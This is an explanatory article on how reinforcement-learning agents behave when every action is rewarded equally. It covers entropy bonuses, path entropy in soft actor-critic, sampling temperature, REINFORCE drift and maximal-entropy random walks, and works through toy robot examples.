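# What Agents Do When Every Option Is Rewarded Equally: Entropy Bonuses, Sampling Temperature and Tie-Breaking

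## Rewards, policies and the places where randomness enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. It works because some actions earn more reward than others. If every option earns the same reward, does the agent do nothing, act at random or do something else?

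Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical story, stands hungry between two equal bales of hay and does nothing. Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, remarks that rational animals would be at a severe disadvantage if they had not evolved ways out of such paralysis. A software agent avoids it because its program runs in a loop, and each pass has to end with an action. A robot stands still only if "stand still" is on its list of actions, which makes standing still one of its options. The remaining possibilities are that the agent acts randomly or does something else, and reward alone doesn't determine which.

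### A robot with two doors

Suppose a robot moves between three rooms. From the hall, it can go left into a closet or right into a workshop. In the closet, its only action is to go back to the hall. The workshop has four levers, and pulling any of them also sends the robot back to the hall. The rooms are the states of this task, and the moves and lever pulls are its actions. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "in the hall, go right eight times in ten". The uniform policy gives every available action in a state the same probability, so the robot chooses each door in the hall with probability one half and each lever in the workshop with probability one quarter.

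A reward follows every action, and what the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

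Suppose that pulling lever 3 gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0. The best plan is to go right, pull lever 3 and repeat. Under that plan, going right from the hall has an action value of about 4.74. Going left first has a value of about 3.84, because the detour through the closet wastes two steps. Reward contributes this difference of about 0.9 to the decision in the hall.

If every action instead gives a reward of 1, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 whichever door the robot takes and whichever lever it pulls, so the gap is zero. A policy is optimal when it puts probability only on actions with the highest value, and here every action has the same value, so every policy is optimal, including always going left, always going right and tossing a coin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning (working out an agent's reward from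 its behaviour), treats this as a problem, because a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible explanation of whatever the agent did. For the same reason, a constant reward, one that is the same for every action in every state, can't be used to predict any particular behaviour.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are best. Adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every action value, so the differences between action values stay the same. Raising the reward from 1 to 6, for example, raises the value of both doors from 10 to 60. But learning algorithms can do much worse after such a shift, because they have to estimate values from experience and must learn the large common part before they can detect small differences.

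The argument also assumes that rewards are summed over the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Suppose the hall has a third door that leads outside and ends the episode (one run of the task). Outside is then a terminal state, and the agent collects nothing after reaching it. With a reward of 0 per step, leaving and staying are equally good. With a reward of 1, leaving at once earns 1 and staying forever earns 10, so staying is better. With a reward of −1, the totals are −1 and −10, so leaving is better. So where episodes can end, a constant reward leaves the agent indifferent only if the constant is zero or the agent can't change how long the episode lasts.

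In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a distinction between choosing and picking that fits the indifferent robot. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine which alternative we take. We pick when we have no preference among the alternatives, as with a bowl of identical candies, an example from Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*. According to *The Concept of Picking*, someone who picks has to fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. That process is hard to observe in a person, but somebody designed most of it in a software agent, so we can examine the design part by part.

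### Entropy and softmax

Two formulas recur in those designs. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the available actions and p is the probability of each. If the robot always goes right, the entropy of its policy in the hall is 0. If it goes right nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.33. Two equally likely doors give ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the most that two options can give, and four equally likely levers give ln 4 ≈ 1.39. More options therefore allow more entropy, which will matter a good deal. Where actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the torque of a motor, an integral replaces the sum and the result can be negative: a uniform spread over an interval of length 2 has entropy ln 2, and over an interval of length one half it has −ln 2.

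Entropy also depends on what the probabilities range over. Taricco's (2026) review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the entropy of single actions from that of whole trajectories, and both from token entropy, the spread of a language model's probabilities over the next word or word fragment. Taricco argues that these quantities are mathematically related but not interchangeable. A robot may have high entropy in the hall and none in the closet, which an average over the two rooms would hide.

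The other formula is softmax. Many agents, language models among them, first give each option a raw score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options b. The divisor T is the sampling temperature. Say the left door has a logit of 1 and the right door a logit of 2. At T = 1 the robot goes right 73% of the time. At T = 2 that falls to 62%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 88%. As T shrinks toward 0, all the probability moves to the right-hand door. If the logits are equal, the probabilities are equal at every T.

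Equal rewards need not produce equal logits, so they need not lead to uniformly random behaviour. The network that outputs the logits starts with arbitrary weights, or with weights from earlier training on something else, and a reward that is the same everywhere does not push the logits towards equality. A robot that starts with a logit of 2 for the right-hand door and 1 for the left can keep that preference indefinitely, unless something else in the objective removes it.

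### Three places where randomness enters

Designers can reward randomness directly in the training loss, the number that a training algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce. They subtract α × H from the loss, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, so policies that spread probability more evenly across actions score better. This term is called a one-step entropy bonus, and the entropy weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) added an entropy maximization strategy to REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more likely. They found that this variant did especially well on their more hierarchically organized tasks. Widely used later algorithms such as A3C and PPO also add entropy to the policy update but not to the return.

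In the robot's hall, the one-step bonus depends only on the probability of choosing each door, so an even split earns 0.69α whatever lies behind them. When reward is constant, the bonus is the only systematic influence on the policy in that state, and it leads to the uniform policy, as the next section shows.

Entropy can also go into the return itself, as though it were a kind of reward. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

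Σ γᵗ [rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))],

where the sum runs over all time steps t and π(·|sₜ) is the policy's spread over actions in the state reached at step t. This is path entropy: the agent gets credit for randomness it will have later as well as for randomness now. Back in the hall, assume the robot pulls the levers uniformly. The right-hand door now has 0.9 × 1.39α ≈ 1.25α of entropy waiting behind it. The left-hand door has none, because the closet allows only one action. Both routes bring the robot back to the hall after two steps, so everything later cancels, and the doors differ in value by 1.25α although they pay exactly the same reward. The one-step bonus, applied in the hall, does not register this difference at all.

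Path entropy was first used to model people. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, wanted to predict human behaviour from a small number of examples, in settings where information arrives step by step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the model treats the observed person as maximizing return plus a bonus for randomizing between actions, so a poor move can count as a random mistake. Later researchers trained agents on the same objective. The best-known result is soft actor-critic, an algorithm for robot control and similar tasks. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, cite Ziebart for the objective and list as one of its advantages that the policy gives equal probability to actions that seem equally attractive. That is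 right, but "attractive" has to include future entropy, so the closet and the workshop are not equally attractive to a soft actor-critic agent even though their rewards are identical.

Most research papers call either design "entropy-regularized" without separating the effects. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) criticize this habit in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* They call the term in the policy update an "entropy cost" and the term in the return an "entropy reward". They prefer not to call the entropy cost a one-step bonus, because a true bonus could favour one action over another by where it leads, whereas the entropy cost treats all the actions in a state alike. They also tested whether the return needs the entropy. Across a large set of continuous control tasks, a version of soft actor-critic with entropy only in the policy update did about as well as the full algorithm, and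 sometimes better. Practitioners can therefore reasonably choose either design, so knowing that an agent had "an entropy term" is not enough to predict what it will do when rewards are equal.

The last place randomness enters is when the agent acts. The trained network produces logits, softmax at temperature T turns them into probabilities, and a random number generator draws one option. T can change between runs without retraining, whereas the entropy weight α acts during training and has a lasting effect on the network's weights.

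### Two quantities called temperature

The entropy weight α and the sampling temperature are both called "temperature". Haarnoja and colleagues call α the temperature parameter, and Taricco notes that the name is common. It comes from physics. In 1995, Sabes and Jordan added an entropy term to a cost function for reinforcement learning and compared the result to free energy, with the negative of the average reward as the energy and a temperature multiplying the entropy. They wrote that weight as T, the letter that now usually stands for sampling temperature.

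The mathematics partly justifies calling both α and T "temperature". In soft actor-critic, each improvement step moves the policy toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action value with future entropy included. This is a softmax with α in place of T. If a network has learned this policy exactly, its logits are Q/α up to a constant, and sampling at temperature T divides them by T, giving Q/(αT). Doubling T therefore flattens the probabilities just as doubling α would if Q stayed fixed. But Q changes with α, because α also sets how much the workshop's four levers add to its value. Raising T makes the robot's choice between the doors more random without adding value to the door with more options behind it.

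The two settings can also have opposite effects on randomness. A language model trained with no entropy bonus (α = 0) still produces varied text at T = 1, as long as its logits give several words a meaningful probability. A robot trained with a large α becomes predictable once its operator sets T to 0, which in most software means taking the top-scoring option every time. If two options then tie exactly for the top score, the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule, not on α or T.

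## Why a one-step entropy bonus leads to uniform choice

Suppose the robot is in the workshop and the choice of lever is the whole task, with nothing to follow. A one-step entropy bonus then makes this the quantity to maximize:

F(π) = Σ π(a)r(a) + αH(π),

where r(a) is the reward for lever a and the sum runs over the four levers. The first term is largest when all the probability sits on the best lever, and the second is largest when every lever has the same probability. To find the best compromise, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one lever to another. Adding probability to lever a raises F at the rate r(a) − α ln π(a) − α. If that rate is higher for lever 1 than for lever 2, moving probability from 2 to 1 increases F. At the maximum no such move helps, so the rate is the same for all four levers. Solving for π(a), with the probabilities summing to 1, gives

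π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(b)/α).

This is again softmax, applied to the rewards. The maximum is unique because the rate for a lever always falls as its probability rises.

If every lever gives the same reward c, each exponential becomes exp(c/α), so each lever's probability is exp(c/α) / (4 exp(c/α)) = 1/4. Because c cancels, the policy is the same whether every lever gives 100 or −3. In *Note on Maximum Entropy RL and Soft Value Iteration*, Sun (2021) derives the same formula with costs instead of rewards and α fixed at 1, and points out that equal costs give the uniform distribution.

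The optimal policy also doesn't depend on the size of the entropy weight α, as long as α is positive. The robot collects c whichever lever it pulls, so F = c + αH(π), and maximizing F means maximizing H. The uniform policy is therefore the only optimum whether α is 0.000001 or 10. If α is 0, every policy is optimal.

The best policy is uniform only when the rewards are exactly equal. If lever 3 gives 0.01 more reward than the others, the best policy pulls it 25.2% of the time at α = 1, 47.5% at α = 0.01 and 99.99% at α = 0.001.

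### How training gets there

The formula gives the destination, but a learning algorithm reaches it by adjusting logits a little at a time. Each update adds to every logit the learning rate η, a step size that the designer chooses, times the rate at which the objective rises with that logit. For a softmax policy with logits z, the entropy part of that rate is

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a)(ln π(a) + H).

The quantity −ln π(a) is large for rare actions, and the entropy H is its average under the policy. The bonus favors actions for which −ln π(a) is above H over those for which it is below. The policy stops changing when all the probabilities are equal.

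If three actions have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80, and its gradients with respect to the logits are about −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15. An update therefore lowers the probability of the most likely action and raises the other two. With ηα = 1, the probabilities are (0.593, 0.272, 0.135) after one update and (0.386, 0.359, 0.255) after five. The middle action's probability is then above one third, and it falls back towards one third as the least likely action's probability continues to rise.

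Under a constant reward, the reward part of the gradient is zero, so each update is ηα times these numbers, and α sets the speed. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, each update is a thousandth of the size it would be with ηα = 1, and the same progress takes roughly 5,000 updates instead of five.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves how fast the policy converges when the algorithm has the exact gradient. For a single decision with constant reward, each update multiplies the spread of the logits around their average by at most 1 − ηα × (the smallest action probability), as long as ηα is no more than 1. In the example above, the bound for the first update is 0.9, and the spread actually shrinks to about 0.75 of its starting size. Mei and colleagues also showed that the smallest probability stays above a positive floor during training,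 so the distance to the optimum shrinks exponentially (linear convergence). Without the entropy term, in problems where one action is best, the shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and they proved that plain softmax policy gradient can't beat that rate.

Exponential convergence can still be slow, because the floor may be tiny. A rare action recovers slowly because its gradient includes the factor π(a). With two actions at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient for the rarer action's logit is about 0.22. At 0.999 and 0.001, it is about 0.007, although that policy is much further from uniform.

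The first of these proofs were for tabular policies, where every state has its own logits. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extended the exponential rate to continuous states and actions, with logits that are weighted sums of fixed features. They assume that the features can represent the action values, including entropy, up to a constant in each state, and they analyse an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps. Their theorem and the multi-state theorem of Mei and colleagues both include entropy in the return, so when there is more than one decision, the policy that training converges to need not be uniform.

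### Training without the bonus

With α = 0, the exact gradient for an action's logit is π(a) times the difference between that action's reward and the policy's average reward. When every action earns the same reward, that difference is zero, so the robot keeps whatever preference it started with.

Most algorithms estimate the gradient from actions the agent took instead of computing it exactly. REINFORCE in its simplest form draws one action, observes the reward R, adds ηR(1 − π(a)) to the logit of the action it drew, and subtracts ηRπ(b) from the logit of each other action b. Averaged over all possible draws, these changes equal η times the exact gradient, so under a constant reward they average to zero, although the individual changes are generally nonzero.

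Consider again the robot in the hall with two doors, which chooses each door with probability 50% and gets a reward of 1 for either, with η = 1. If it goes left, the left logit rises by 0.5, the right logit falls by 0.5, and the probability of going left becomes 73%. If it goes left again, the probability becomes 82%. The first two choices match in 73% of runs, and after those two steps the robot has an 82% chance of choosing the same door again, even though both doors are rewarded equally.

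The favourite can still change. When the robot turns left 73% of the time, another left turn widens the gap between the logits by 0.54, while a right turn narrows it by 1.46. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel, so the gap behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game with limited stakes. It can't settle at any finite value because the updates there don't shrink to zero. Over an unlimited run, it therefore swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The robot goes almost always left for long stretches and almost always right for others, and its final preference depends on when the designer stops training.

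This fits a theorem in *Small steps no more* (2025) that the plain algorithm never ends up drawing only one action forever, at any constant learning rate. As π(a) approaches 1, the factor 1 − π(a) makes further updates towards action a very small. The paper proves convergence to the best action only where no two actions have the same average reward, and leaves ties as an open question.

A faster variant, the natural policy gradient, does not slow down in this way. For a softmax policy, it adds ηR/π(a) to the logit of the drawn action, an increase of at least ηR. In the hall, the first left turn raises the probability of left to 88%, the second to 96% and the third to 98.5%. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that, after its first step, the robot has about an 82% chance of never using the other door.

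Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this locking-in for unequal rewards, where it can leave the agent on the worse action. They gave one action a reward of 1 and the other 0, and used a baseline of −1. A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before each update, and it doesn't change the average update if it doesn't depend on the action. Subtracting this baseline raised the rewards to 2 and 1. They did 100 runs at each of three learning rates, and the share that ended up on the worse action was 5%, 14% and 22%. They call this behaviour committal. When rewards minus baseline are positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done.

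They also showed that noise alone can't explain it. On a three-action problem, they compared a lower and a higher baseline that gave equally variable updates. With the lower baseline, policies quickly became nearly deterministic and some settled on an inferior action, while all 15 plotted runs with the higher baseline reached the best action. In a four-room grid world, policies with lower baselines again lost entropy faster, and the agent with the lowest baseline never learned to reach a goal within the time limit. In their analysis, plain policy gradient converges to the better of two actions, but in their experiments it could stay near the worse one for a long time.

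*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains why the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, works. This baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the natural policy gradient from locking onto an inferior action even though the variance of the updates remains unbounded.

These results carry over to constant rewards because the baseline b enters the update only through R − b, as in the algorithm in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024). If b equals the constant reward, every sampled update is exactly zero, and the policy stays at its initialization, as it would with the exact gradient. If b is below the reward, the agent tends to repeat its actions, and if b is above it, each draw makes the chosen action less likely next time. A reward of zero with no baseline also leaves the policy unchanged, but adding a positive baseline changes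 the policy because samples with zero return then get negative weights, as *Zero Collapse* (2026) notes.

In practice, a second network called the critic estimates the baseline, and its errors can be systematic. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that train in several versions of an environment with one critic for all of them. If every action pays 1 in one building and 0.4 in another, and the robot trains equally in both, the best estimate from a critic that can't distinguish the buildings is 0.7. That leaves +0.3 after every action in the first building and −0.3 in the second, so the policy keeps changing even though all actions within each building pay the same. Giving the critic a label for the environment, in the better of the paper's two designs, raised the combined score on unseen levels of 16 video games by 40.8%.

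Language systems provide some evidence of this drift too. In 2019, *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* described a "peakiness effect", in which REINFORCE makes a translation model's most likely words even more likely. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that when every translation earned a reward of 1, the model's distribution became more peaked and its translations got worse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the translations improved by only 0.09 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Earlier researchers had reported that a constant reward produced gains comparable to those from a real one, so the results differ on translation quality, although both sets of experiments showed peaking.

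### The bonus in A3C and PPO

A3C, the algorithm that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, combines a critic with an entropy bonus. For each action it changes the network's weights in the direction

(R − V(s)) ∇ln π(a|s) + β∇H(π(·|s)),

where R is now the estimated return, V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and β is their name for the entropy weight α. They used β = 0.01 for Atari games and a car-racing simulator, and 0.0001 for continuous control. Their reason for including the term was to stop the policy from becoming deterministic too early. They did not intend it to settle ties, but it does. When the reward is constant, the agent can't change the length of the episode, and the critic is accurate, R − V(s) is zero and only the entropy term remains.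 It moves the robot towards the uniform policy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also combines an advantage term with an optional entropy bonus. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) multiply each action's estimated advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average, by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They then clip this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive for larger changes. If all the advantages are zero, the clipped term is zero whatever the ratio, so clipping does not restrain the entropy bonus. Schulman and colleagues gave the bonus a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari and left it out of their simulated robot tests. A PPO agent may therefore have no entropy bonus, and without one, a constant reward with an accurate critic leaves the policy unchanged. The bonus is still a standard part of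 PPO. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) presents it as PPO's way of ensuring enough exploration, and proposes a different regularizer.

### Why trained policies are only roughly uniform

The critic takes time to learn that all states have equal value. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, both the closet and the workshop are worth 10, but a partly trained critic might estimate 9.8 for the closet and 10.3 for the workshop. Going right, to the workshop, then appears 0.45 better than going left, after discounting. Training strengthens that preference until the critic's estimates improve, and the entropy bonus then removes it.

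Normalizing advantages, a common practice, can make small errors important. The version of PPO in *Beyond Softmax* (2025) does this within each small batch of experience, which ordinarily means subtracting the advantages' average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the advantages should all be zero but contain errors of about 0.001, the division enlarges those errors to about 1, while the entropy coefficient stays the same. The bonus is then opposed by noise about as strong as a real reward signal.

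Random changes from sampled updates can easily outweigh the entropy bonus for a while. In the two-door example without a baseline, when the robot goes left 73% of the time, a bonus with α = 0.01 narrows the gap between the logits by about 0.004 per update. Another left turn widens it by 0.54, more than a hundred times as much. Any positive α gives the uniform policy at the optimum of F and in training with exact gradients, but with sampled updates, a small α may leave the policy far from uniform at any given moment. A more accurate baseline helps, as does a smaller learning rate, because the random changes then average out over more updates.

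A neural network uses the same weights to produce the logits for every state, so an update that evens out the probabilities of the doors in the hall may also change those of the levers in the workshop. The bonus acts directly only in states that the agent visits, so a robot that almost never enters the workshop gets little pressure to choose equally among the levers there. With continuous actions, a uniform policy may not exist. Mnih and colleagues used a normal distribution for such actions, and its entropy keeps growing as it widens.

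Finally, going from nearly uniform to exactly uniform choice improves F very little. A robot that pulls one lever 40% of the time and each of the others 20% has an entropy of 1.33, which is 96% of the maximum of 1.39. At α = 0.01, removing that preference would improve F by only about 0.0005.

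## When future randomness counts, the agent favours branches with more options

With path entropy, the robot's door to the workshop has a higher value than its door to the closet, even when every action earns the same reward, because the workshop offers more choices. How strongly the robot favours the workshop depends on the values of the two rooms, which can be found by solving a pair of equations.

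### The soft Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can come next. The soft Bellman equations do this with entropy included:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = max [Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + αH(π(·|s))]

Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the maximum is over all ways of spreading probability across the actions in s. V(s), the soft value of s, is the expected future reward plus the weighted future entropy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) also writes it as the average of Q plus α times the entropy.

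The maximum in the second equation is the lever problem of the previous section with Q in place of the reward. It has the same softmax solution, and inserting that solution gives

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

If one action's Q is far above the rest, V is close to that Q. If k actions tie, V exceeds their common Q by α ln k, so each extra option that is as good as the others raises the state's value.

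At zero reward, only the entropy is left:

V(s) = α ln Σ exp((γ/α) Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, studied agents that have no other objective. They offer this as a theory of why animals move and explore, and call it the maximum occupancy principle. They proved that the equation has exactly one solution, and that a computer can find it by starting from any values and applying the equation repeatedly.

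### When the policy is uniform

Suppose that every state has k actions and that the task never ends. If V is the same in every state, the equation becomes V = α ln k + γV, so

V = α ln k/(1 − γ).

This is the equation's only solution. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, every state has a value of about 13.9. Every action then has the same Q, so the policy is uniform. A constant reward raises every value by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged.

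Under this condition, a maximum-entropy agent with nothing to gain does act uniformly at random, as is often claimed. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that in open space their agent likewise reduces to a random walk, taking each available action with equal probability. The agent also acts uniformly under a weaker condition, that all the actions within each state lead to futures with the same expected soft value. For example, a hall with two doors that both open onto four-lever workshops meets the weaker condition, even though the hall has two actions and each workshop has four.

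The optimal policy at zero reward does not depend on α. Dividing the equation by α and writing U for V/α gives

U(s) = ln Σ exp(γ Σ p(s′|s, a) U(s′)),

and α has disappeared. Multiplying α by ten multiplies every soft value by ten, but softmax then divides by an α that is also ten times larger. An agent with α = 0.001 and one with α = 10 have the same best policy, whether or not that policy is uniform.

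This cancellation happens only if the values are exact. In soft actor-critic, a network estimates Q, and the policy divides that estimate, including its errors, by α. Suppose the random initial weights produce a difference of 0.01 between the estimates for two actions that should tie. At α = 1, this difference changes the odds between them by 1%. At α = 0.01, it makes one action 2.7 times as likely as the other until training removes the error.

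### The robot's doors again

The robot's building does not meet the condition, because the closet and the workshop offer different numbers of actions. With zero reward, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the soft values are 7.90 for the hall, 7.11 for the closet and 8.49 for the workshop. The right-hand door therefore has the same advantage of 1.25 as before, and under softmax the robot goes right with probability 78%. The levers in the workshop all lead back to the hall, so the robot still pulls each one a quarter of the time.

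An even split between the doors has an entropy of 0.69, and the 78:22 split has 0.53. The robot therefore gives up 0.16 in the hall but gains about 0.35 by visiting the workshop more often. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that this kind of balance between long-run entropy and the greedy pursuit of entropy at each step presumably lets such agents look goal-directed without being given a goal.

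The robot is more likely to choose the workshop when the discount factor γ is higher. The probability of going right is 4^γ/(1 + 4^γ), which is 50% at γ = 0, 67% at γ = 0.5, 78% at γ = 0.9, and close to 80% as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0 the future has no weight, so the result is the same as with a one-step bonus. The limit is 80% because four of the five different round trips from the hall go through the workshop on the right, and the other goes through the closet.

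### Counting paths

Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, give an example in which this counting is exact. From the first state, one action leads straight to the end. The other leads to a second state with n actions, each of which also leads to the end. Moves out of the first state earn a reward r and all later moves earn nothing, so every path earns r in total. Without discounting, the second state has a soft value of α ln n, and the probability of taking the direct route is

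exp(r/α) / (exp(r/α) + exp((r + α ln n)/α)) = 1/(n + 1).

Both r and α cancel. The agent takes the direct route 10% of the time when n = 9 and 1% of the time when n = 99, even though its two actions earn the same reward.

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, reached the same conclusion from a different problem. They wanted robots to carry out tasks, such as security patrols, along routes that an observer can't predict. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with two further options and the other leads to no further choice. The policy with the most entropy takes the first action with probability 2/3 and then chooses evenly between the two options, so each of the three possible paths has probability 1/3 and the entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Choosing evenly at every step would give the paths probabilities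 of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an entropy of 1.04.

In both examples the agent is uniform over whole paths instead of single actions. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) derives the general rule. Suppose that each action has a definite result, that every path eventually ends, and that there is no discounting. The probability of a path is then the product of its action probabilities:

exp((r₀ + V(s₁) − V(s₀))/α) × exp((r₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁))/α) × …

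Every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The value at the end of the path is zero, which leaves

P(path) = exp((total reward − V(s₀))/α).

V(s₀) is the same for all paths from the starting state, so two paths with equal total reward have equal probability, however many choices each involves.

When every reward is zero, the soft value is therefore V(s) = α ln N(s), where N(s) is the number of paths from s to the end. The policy moves from s to s′ with probability N(s′)/N(s). If the reward is constant but not zero, paths of different lengths earn different totals. The next section covers this case, along with how episodes end.

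A choice anywhere down a branch affects all the decisions that lead to it. Mohammadpour and colleagues describe this as a compounding effect, since the Bellman equation passes the extra value back to every state from which the agent can reach the choice. Without discounting, the distance to the choice doesn't matter. With γ = 0.9, a nine-way choice one step down a branch raises the probability of that branch from 50% to 88% if the alternative offers no choices, while a nine-way choice ten steps down raises it to 68%. Rescaling the entropy in each state by its maximum weakens the effect, as a later section explains.

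### Many paths to one outcome, and many outcomes of one action

An agent that chooses uniformly among paths can still favour some results, because more paths lead to them. For example, suppose a robot picks up blocks one at a time from a set of three and may stop once it has at least one. It can end up with any of seven collections, all equally rewarded. Because the order of picking up blocks matters, one path ends with block A alone, two end with A and B, and six end with all three. There are fifteen paths across all seven collections. Without discounting, the robot finishes with all three blocks 6/15 = 40% of the time and with A alone 7% of the time.

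This matters to researchers who want an agent to sample objects, since they usually care about the object and not the order in which it was built. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes generative flow networks, which learn to build each object with a probability proportional to its reward. It points out that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning multiplies this probability by the number of paths to the object. Objects that take longer to build typically have exponentially more paths, so the agent produces them far too often.

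*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) removes the bias by changing the reward so that all the paths to an object share a single unit of weight. Each order of picking up the three blocks then counts for one sixth on average, and the robot finishes with each of the seven collections equally often. The designer can divide the unit among the paths in different ways. According to *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024), the designer can keep the paths as random as possible by tracing them backwards from the object and picking each earlier state in proportion to the number of paths that reach it.

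Suppose the hall has a lift that stops with equal probability at the closet, which has one option, or the workshop, which has four. The soft Bellman equation averages the values of the two rooms before taking the exponential. As γ approaches 1, the lift therefore counts as two options, the geometric mean of one and four, rather than their ordinary average of 2.5. The lift's randomness adds nothing to this count, because H measures only the randomness of the agent's own actions.

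Designers can count that randomness too. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues include a second term, weighted by β, for the entropy of what happens after an action. In one of their examples, one action leads by chance to either of two states, another leads to a single state, and all three states have identical futures. The agent takes the uncertain action twice as often as the other when β equals α, and equally often when β is zero.

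Another simulated agent could open or close a fence by pressing a lever. The fence restricted only the movement of a pet that wandered at random, not the agent's own. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, as expected if the pet's freedom had no effect on the agent's options. With β equal to α, it was open almost all the time. Agents that "maximize entropy" can therefore behave quite differently in the same situation, depending on whose randomness the designer counts.

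### The long-run limit

Without discounting, total entropy doesn't help compare policies in a task that never ends. In a two-state example from Savas and colleagues, every policy that keeps randomizing has infinite total entropy. The average entropy per step, called the entropy rate, is still finite. If each action has a definite result, exactly one random walk maximizes this rate.

Physicists arrived at this walk without any reference to reinforcement learning. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, considered a particle that hops between the nodes of a network. An ordinary random walk picks each neighbouring node with equal probability. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes this as maximizing entropy locally, at each node by itself. The maximal-entropy random walk maximizes it over whole trajectories, and its probability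 of hopping from node i to a neighbour j is

P(i→j) = ψ(j)/(λψ(i)).

The positive numbers λ and ψ(i) satisfy λψ(i) = Σ ψ(j), where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. This makes λ the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links and ψ the matching eigenvector. The number of paths of t steps grows in proportion to λᵗ, so λ is the effective number of options per step. ψ(i) measures how many long paths start from node i compared with the other nodes.

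With zero reward, the soft Bellman equation leads to the same equation. As γ approaches 1, the soft values grow without limit, but the differences between them converge. If we write ψ(i) for exp(V(i)/α), up to a common factor, the soft Bellman equation becomes λψ(i) = Σ ψ(j) in this limit. A far-sighted agent that maximises path entropy and receives no reward is therefore a maximal-entropy random walker.

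In a line of four nodes, numbered 1 to 4 and each linked to the next, λ ≈ 1.618 (the golden ratio) and ψ is proportional to (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1). From node 2, the walker moves inward to node 3 with probability 1.618/(1.618 × 1.618) ≈ 0.618 and outward to node 1 with probability 1/(1.618 × 1.618) ≈ 0.382. Node 3 is more likely because the walker can go either way from there, whereas from node 1 it can only return to node 2.

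These numbers are right because they make the two trips that return to node 2 after two steps equally likely. The trip through node 1 has probability 0.382 × 1 = 0.382, and the trip through node 3 has probability 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382. Burda and colleagues proved that, in this kind of walk, all trajectories with the same length and endpoints are equally likely. In an ordinary random walk, the trips through nodes 1 and 3 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.25.

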